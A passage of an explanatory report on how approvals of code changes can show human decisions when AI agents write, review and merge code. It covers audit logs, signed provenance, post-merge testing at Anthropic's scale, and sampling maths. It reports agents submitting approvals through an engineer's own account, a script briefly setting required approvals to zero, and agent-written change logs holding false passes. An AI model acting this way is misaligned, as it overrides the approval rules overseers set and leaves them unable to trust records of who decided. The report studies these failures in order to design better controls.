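PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), guidance from the US regulator of company auditors, warns that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. Auditors should also look for what the reviewer investigated, what they concluded and whether anyone acted on it. The alert also cautions against assuming that a control works because no errors have come to light. This guidance concerns financial reporting, not SOC 2, but its reasoning applies to code review too. For example, a lack of production incidents wouldn't prove that reviewers were paying attention.

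By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes with only agent-submitted approvals had reached production. Manji expects that an auditor would mistake these approvals for his own, and he proposes disclosing how agents submitted them. No auditor has yet assessed the evidence.

### Who merges agents' changes in public repositories

The gap between acting and deciding also affects much larger studies. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) identified who made the first commit and who merged each of 29,585 completed pull requests in the AIDev dataset, most of them from mid-2025. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but nearly all the merges came from people's accounts.

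Automated accounts performed only 54 merges in the dataset. In 33 of these, a person had already reviewed the change, so Chung and Hassan treat the merge as a human decision that the bot carried out. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent might have decided to merge them, or a person might have set up automatic merging in advance or waived the usual rules, and the event history looks the same in each case.

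The researchers also couldn't measure how carefully people had reviewed the changes. In their data, a thorough review and a 30-second glance followed by "looks good to me" each appear as one review event.

They call the 21 merges an upper bound on how often agents decided for themselves, but that holds only for merges under accounts they could identify as automated. They classified an account as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and counted every other account as human. An agent using an ordinary personal login would count as human, so the merges that Manji's sessions made through his account presumably would too.

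Their finding that people keep almost all the authority to merge is therefore about accounts. It may still have been true of people in mid-2025, when fewer teams ran agents the way Bashi AI does. To find out, researchers would need information from inside each team, as Manji had.

### How much one company's audit can establish

The 27% figure comes from two weeks at one startup with three engineers, so it is not a reliable estimate of how common the practice is elsewhere. The rate could be zero at a company whose agents have their own accounts and far higher at one with a single overworked reviewer.

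Manji also directed the agents he studied, administered the repository, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. Many of the findings reflect badly on Manji's own process, which makes deliberate flattery less likely, but he could still have overlooked incidents that nobody wrote down. Client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the matching, but he plans to publish the scripts for the gate test.

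Some of the history is also uncertain. Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't give him access to the organisation's audit log through the API, so he reconstructed rule changes from transcripts and the team's change log. Agents had helped write the change log, and it contained the four false passes. He used these sources only for dates and causes, and checked the result of every gate test against GitHub's records.

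The conclusion that an approval record can't identify who made the decision depends much less on the sample. It follows from what GitHub stores, and one approval that an agent submitted through a person's account is enough to demonstrate it.

### A channel no agent can use

Better logs would solve part of the problem. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, entries for its own agents mark the actor as an AI agent, name the person who initiated the event, and identify the agent session if the event came from one. Enterprise owners can view 180 days of this activity. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes the link from each Copilot commit to its session as permanent, whereas Manji's local transcripts disappear after a month.

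These features wouldn't have identified Bashi AI's agents, which acted through ordinary user accounts. Even with Copilot, the person who started a task may not be the one who decided to accept the result.

Other proposals would record how authority passes from a person to an agent. *HDP* (2026) describes a digital token that records which person gave an authorisation and what it covers. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, and anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain. Manji could have used such a token to show that he had authorised his reviewing session to approve pull requests. But if he had authorised it to approve anything it judged sound, the chain would be valid for all 71 merges without showing that he had considered any of them.

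*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of evidence, a proof that one specific request satisfied a policy. It separates this proof from evidence of the agent's identity and evidence that the action took place. A valid proof would not necessarily mean that a person decided, because the policy could let an agent approve requests on its own judgement.

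An approval record shows that a person decided only if it comes through a channel that no agent can use. Otherwise an agent could write "approved by Manji" in a log, and a reader would have no other evidence of the approval. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and giving only people credentials that can approve changes. The platform must also be set up not to count agents' approvals, which can be done by listing only people as code owners.

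GitLab already has an option to make approvers sign in again. GitLab's *Add optional SAML Auth requirement for MR approval* explains that some organisations must follow standards that require authentication before each approval. An agent might still get past this step if it controls a browser in which the person is already signed in. A physical security key that somebody must touch for each approval would be harder for an agent to use.

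Manji's sessions approved 86 pull requests in 19 days, or between four and five a day. Submitting these approvals himself would have taken only a few minutes, though reading the changes would have taken much longer. A separate channel can't prevent him from approving changes he hasn't read.

An approval record should include what the approval means. US rules on electronic signatures in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) require a signed record to include the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. GitHub's approval record has no field for what the reviewer did.

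PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) defines approval more precisely. It documents a tool that uses language models to help merge approved changes into a machine learning library. A maintainer's approval means that the tool may trust the exact current state of the files and all the visible text on the pull request page. The tool stops if anything arrives later from an untrusted source. The maintainer therefore vouches for the comments as well as the code, which matters because the tool might treat a comment as an instruction.

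For the sign-up form, the charity could require a colleague to approve the head commit from an account no agent can access. She could add that she tested an address with a plus sign, confirmed where the data goes, and relied on an agent's review for the rest. If the form later fails, the trustees will know which parts a person checked.

Not every change needs such a record. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that independent parties confirm the conditions for an important action before it proceeds, but does not specify which actions need this confirmation. A team that lets agents approve low-risk changes could record those approvals under the agents' names, along with the policy that allowed them and the person who adopted it. If Bashi AI had done this, an auditor could have judged whether the policy was acceptable without mistaking the agents' approvals for Manji's.

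Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. Before the auditor tests the company's controls, he plans to give the agents separate identities and require approval from a human code owner.

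## Can checks after the merge replace approval before it?

Bashi AI merged about nine changes a day, so its engineers could give each one some attention before it entered main. A company whose agents merge thousands a day can't have people look at each one. One proposal is to merge changes quickly and look for faults afterwards. Automated tests run on the merged code, people or other agents audit a sample of the changes, and the team reverts whatever turns out to be wrong.

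### Testing at 30,000 merges a day

Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like a peak, because Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day early that month and a maximum of 30,401 on 9 September.

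At 30,000 merges a day, a change merges every 2.9 seconds. If testing a change takes half an hour (an invented figure), about 600 others merge before the tests finish, so the result applies to an outdated version of main. Base Power Company's *Merge, Don't Queue* makes the same point about a much smaller volume, calling a green checkmark "a statement about the past".

A merge queue tests changes in combination before they merge. If 600 changes are in line and each has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that all of them pass is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Whenever one fails, the queue must rebuild and retest every combination behind it. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese trade report on Anthropic's post, explains that a queue which locks the whole repository for each merge doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates on automated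 tests after the merge and before deployment.

The company also replaced Git, the version control system that GitHub and GitLab are built on, with its own system, Scion. Every full copy of a Git repository includes the history and works offline, whereas Scion keeps the history on servers, which also carry out commits and merges. Scion stores each change as a list of changed files with pointers to their contents, so the servers can accept many changes at once without locking anything. The drawback, according to InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026), is that developers can no longer work independently of the servers.

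Testing after the merge makes faults harder to trace. Uber's *Bypassing large diffs in SubmitQueue* argues that when the main branch is broken in a codebase with thousands of changes a day, developers struggle to find the cause and have less confidence in releasing anything. To avoid this, Uber built a merge queue, SubmitQueue, that builds and tests everything a change affects before merging the change. *Keeping master green at scale*, by Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, reports that SubmitQueue kept every version of the main branch passing at thousands of commits a day.

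Suppose the tests fail on a batch of 600 merged changes and one change is responsible. The team can test the version halfway through the batch, keep halving the remaining range, and find the faulty change in at most ten runs. At half an hour each, that takes up to five hours, during which more than 6,000 further changes merge. Running several tests at once is faster, but some of the later changes may still rely on the faulty one, so reverting it could break them.

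Anthropic has Claude fix the resulting conflicts, according to @IT. It also assigns Claude agents to watch individual parts of its infrastructure for unusual behaviour. An agent's repair is usually quicker than untangling a revert, but it is a new change that could contain a new fault, whereas a revert returns the code to a version the team has already run.

### Approval and deployment at Anthropic

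Anthropic has moved much of its testing to after the merge, but it still uses reviewing agents and some human approvals beforehand. According to Clinton, conventional security scanners also check pull requests.

Scion itself is one of the systems where people still look at every change. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the company as saying that team members review every change request, although they now consider its intent instead of reading each line. The engineers often had to tell Claude "no" because it sometimes broke the system's basic constraints or prepared for problems that would never arise. Tests catch such changes only if someone has written a test for the constraint.

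The tests also run before deployment, so there is still a gate between merged changes and users. The charity's workflow, by contrast, deploys whatever enters main straight to its website, so a test that starts after the merge may finish after visitors have begun using the new form. To copy Anthropic's arrangement, the charity would first have to separate merging from deploying, for example by sending main to a private trial site and releasing only versions that have passed the tests there.

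The charity would gain little from replacing approval with checks after the merge, because few teams merge too quickly for a queue to handle. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company that roughly doubled its peak daily merges with AI. Seventy merges in an eight-hour day is about one every seven minutes. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) says that over the past year its customers pushed code 50% more often and created 40% more automated test and deployment runs. GitLab is developing a product for this problem, so it has a reason to emphasise the strain, but the growth it reports is still far below Anthropic's. Anthropic expects other companies to meet similar limits within six to twelve months.

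Running more tests also requires more machines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's volume of automated build and test jobs rose 25-fold in six months. The company patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution.

### What each record can prove

Tests check for faults that somebody anticipated. An audit can also show who made a change, which rules applied and what the agent was told to do, but only if the team recorded those details.

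A platform's audit log lists actions such as changing a setting or adding a member, with the account and the time. It can prove that an account did something, but not who made the decision, as the approvals at Bashi AI showed. By default, GitHub keeps most entries for 180 days, but keeps Git events such as pushes and clones for only seven. If the charity discovers in March that its form has been sending data to the wrong address since June, the entries from June will already have been deleted. Organisations on GitHub's enterprise plan can stream the log to their own storage and keep it for longer.

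An auditor can use the history of protection settings to see which gates were on at the time of a merge. A daily copy of the settings would almost certainly miss the ten seconds in which a script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, but a log of changes would include both the removal and the restoration. GitHub records changes to protection rules as events, keeps earlier versions of rulesets, and logs an event when an administrator overrides a branch's protection. This history can prove that a merge needed an approval, but it can't prove that the approver read the change.

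A signed commit carries a digital signature made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone holding the private key signed the commit and that nobody has altered it since. An agent on a developer's computer may be able to use the developer's key, in which case the signature is valid but wrongly suggests that the developer made the commit. When GitHub combines a branch's commits into one at the merge, it signs the new commit with its own key, so the author's signature doesn't reach main.

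Signed provenance covers the path from source code to finished file. The open framework in-toto defines a format for signed statements about each step in making software, and SLSA uses that format to describe builds. A build statement identifies the finished file by its hash (a short code calculated from the contents) and records the build service and the source commit. Another charity that installs the sign-up form as a package can use the statement to check that the file came from the published source and not from somebody's laptop. SLSA's third build level requires the service to keep its signing key away from the build steps, so an agent that rewrites the build script can't forge the statement. The provenance will still be valid if the source contains the wrong address.

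A session identifier links a change to the agent session that produced it. An auditor can then read the session's transcript to see the instructions, the commands and the order of events. Manji found this way that agents had submitted his approvals. The link is more reliable if the platform adds it, because anyone can write or omit a line in a commit message. A transcript doesn't show whether a person read the diff on their own screen.

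Central logging collects these events in one place. At Anthropic, every automated approval, tool call and message between agents goes into the security team's monitoring system, along with the information behind it. Clinton says the team treats agents as "a new type of insider threat" and raises alerts when they do something they shouldn't. This would help with the agent that asked another agent to push a fix, because a central log would contain the first agent's request as well as the second agent's push, which is all that GitHub's log would show. A central log can't include actions that agents take through systems the company doesn't log.

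A record that an agent can write or alter isn't independent evidence of what that agent did. Bashi AI's change log, with its four false passes, is one example. An agent's explanation of why it approved a change is useful for finding faulty rules, but it is still the agent's account. The software that carries out the agent's commands should write the log entries, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to edit or delete them. The team can also include in each entry a hash of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry must then rewrite every later one to avoid a mismatch, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose that too.

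### How much a sample finds

Even good records don't help if nobody reads them, and at this volume people can read only a sample.

Suppose a team reviews a randomly chosen share *s* of its approvals, and a reviewer who looks at a bad one spots it with probability *d*. Each bad approval then has a probability *s* × *d* of being both chosen and spotted, and a probability 1 − *sd* of escaping. If there are *k* bad approvals and they escape independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − *sd*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

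1 − (1 − *sd*)ᵏ

The following figures are illustrative. With *s* = 5% and *k* = 10:

| Sampling method | Chance that the reviewer spots a bad approval (*d*) | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of all approvals | 100% | 40% |
| Random 5% of all approvals | 50% | 22% |
| Half of the approvals in the most sensitive tenth of the code, if all ten bad ones are there | 50% | 94% |

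If approvals are spread evenly over the code, the last row requires as many reviews as the others. It shows why Anthropic weights its sample towards risky code. But this sample would miss all ten bad approvals if they were all in the other nine tenths of the code. To guard against this, a team could also review a small random sample of all approvals.

Finding one bad approval also leaves the other nine in place. In the second row, the team finds an average of only 0.25 of the ten. Sampling is therefore a poor way to remove individual faults but a reasonable way to discover that an approval policy is broken, provided the team then searches for similar cases. If the log records the rule and model version behind each approval, the team can find every other approval that relied on them.

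Sampling works less well for serious faults that occur only once. With a random 5% sample and *d* = 50%, the team has a 2.5% chance of finding any single bad approval. There would have to be about 119 bad approvals for the team to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Reviewing a sample of changes after they merge takes more time as the number of merges grows. If agents approved all 30,000 changes in a day, a 5% sample would contain 1,500, which would take 375 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A team whose agents approve 36 changes a day would need to review about two.

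### What a team can undo

Whatever an audit finds, it finds after the merge. How much that matters depends on what the change has already done:

| Action | What the team can undo | What may remain | When the decisive check has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge not yet deployed | The change to the code | Effects of any workflow the merge started | Before deployment |
| Deployed feature | The feature, by switching it off | Whatever users saw, sent or lost in the meantime | Soon after release, if early harm is small |
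| Database change | An added field, or deleted data that is in a backup | Data written since the backup | Before anything deletes or overwrites data |
| Leaked secret | A password or token, by replacing it | Copies, and anything done with them | Before the push or upload |
| Published package | Further downloads | Installed copies and the effects of their code | Before publication |

Checks after a merge can largely replace approval before it, as long as nothing deploys until they finish and the merge doesn't start a workflow with access to secrets. The main harm from a mistake is then the time other developers lose while main is broken. The repository should also be private, since outsiders can copy code from a public one immediately.

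**Deployed features** can often be reversed within minutes if the team has prepared. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off, for all users or only some, without a new deployment. In August 2026, an Anthropic team used flags while making claude.ai about three times faster. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that the team merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks, put the risky ones behind nearly 200 flags, and released the riskiest to employees first. The team said that none of the changes caused a rollback or an incident that affected customers.

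That result supports releasing in stages, but it doesn't show that approval can be dropped, because people approved every change. Zero incidents in 3,000 changes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000, or about 30 incidents a day at 30,000 merges a day.

Staged release limits harm by exposing fewer people to a fault before somebody notices it. Suppose the charity gets ten sign-ups an hour and takes 12 hours to discover that a new version of the form sends data to the wrong address. If every visitor gets the new version, 120 people's details are sent there, compared with about six people's if only one visitor in 20 gets it. But a problem that affects fewer people may also take longer to notice.

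ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Claude Ship's PR Steward agent, which repairs pull requests, comments after each push on what it changed and how to undo it. This helps anyone who has to revert the code quickly, but reverting it wouldn't retrieve those six people's details.

**Database changes** need more care, because reverting the code doesn't undo changes to the data. If an agent adds a field for a phone number, the charity can ignore or delete it later. If the agent deletes the field that records whether donors agreed to receive email, the earlier version of the site may not work, and restoring last night's backup would lose today's sign-ups. A common precaution is to add the new field, copy the data, run both fields side by side, and then delete the old one. The team can check the first three steps after the merge. The deletion should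 wait for a separate approval, preferably after somebody has confirmed that the backup can be restored.

**Leaked secrets** are harder to contain. A password deleted from a file remains in the repository's history, and removing it from there doesn't remove it from other people's copies. The team has to replace the password and assume that someone has used it. Donors whose home addresses leak can't replace them. A check before the push helps most, and it can be automated. GitHub can scan a push for recognisable passwords and tokens and block the push if it finds any. The scan won't recognise a donor's address, so it is safer to keep personal data out of the agent's reach.

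**Published packages** can't be recalled once another machine has installed them, so their release controls have to work before publication. PyPI quickly removed Claude Mythos 5's package, but some systems had already run it.

### How quickly teams would have to notice

For deployed features, the value of approval before the merge depends on how long a fault would last without it. The earlier invented example had a 2% defect rate and 20 points of extra detection from human review. If a defect costs $100 for each hour it is live and the team takes five hours to find and reverse it, the loss is $500 and the review saves an average of $2. If the team takes half an hour, the review saves an average of 20 cents. But if the defect exposes the donor list and costs $100,000 in the first minute, the review saves an average of $400 however quickly the team reacts.

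Results from companies that use automated approval don't yet include these times. Clinton cites Intercom, a customer service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. That suggests the company breaks its service less often, repairs it faster, or both. Since people presumably still approved most of the other 81%, the improvement can't be credited to automatic approval alone. Downtime also leaves out faults that don't stop the service, such as a form that sends data to the wrong place.

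To judge whether later checks are enough, a team would need four times for each faulty change: when it merged, when it deployed, when the fault was detected, and when the team had reversed its effects. It should also record whether a test, a monitoring agent, an auditor or a user found the fault, and what harm remained after the rollback. Averages could mislead. If 99 faults last ten minutes and one lasts 30 days, the average is about seven hours, which is far from the length of any of them. The team would need the slowest cases for each type of change, and it would have to keep looking for faults for months, because undetected ones are missing from the figures.

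A team still could not tell from these records how many faults prior approval would have stopped. It could find out by randomly assigning its reversible changes either to approval before the merge or to an audit afterwards. Suppose changes approved before the merge cause one incident per 1,000, and changes audited afterwards cause two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the team would need about 23,500 changes in each group. Anthropic, at its peak rate, would merge enough changes for both groups in less than two days. Honeycomb, at 70 a day, would need about 22 months, so smaller companies would have to pool their results. The trial should exclude package releases and data deletions, because without prior approval they could cause irreversible losses.
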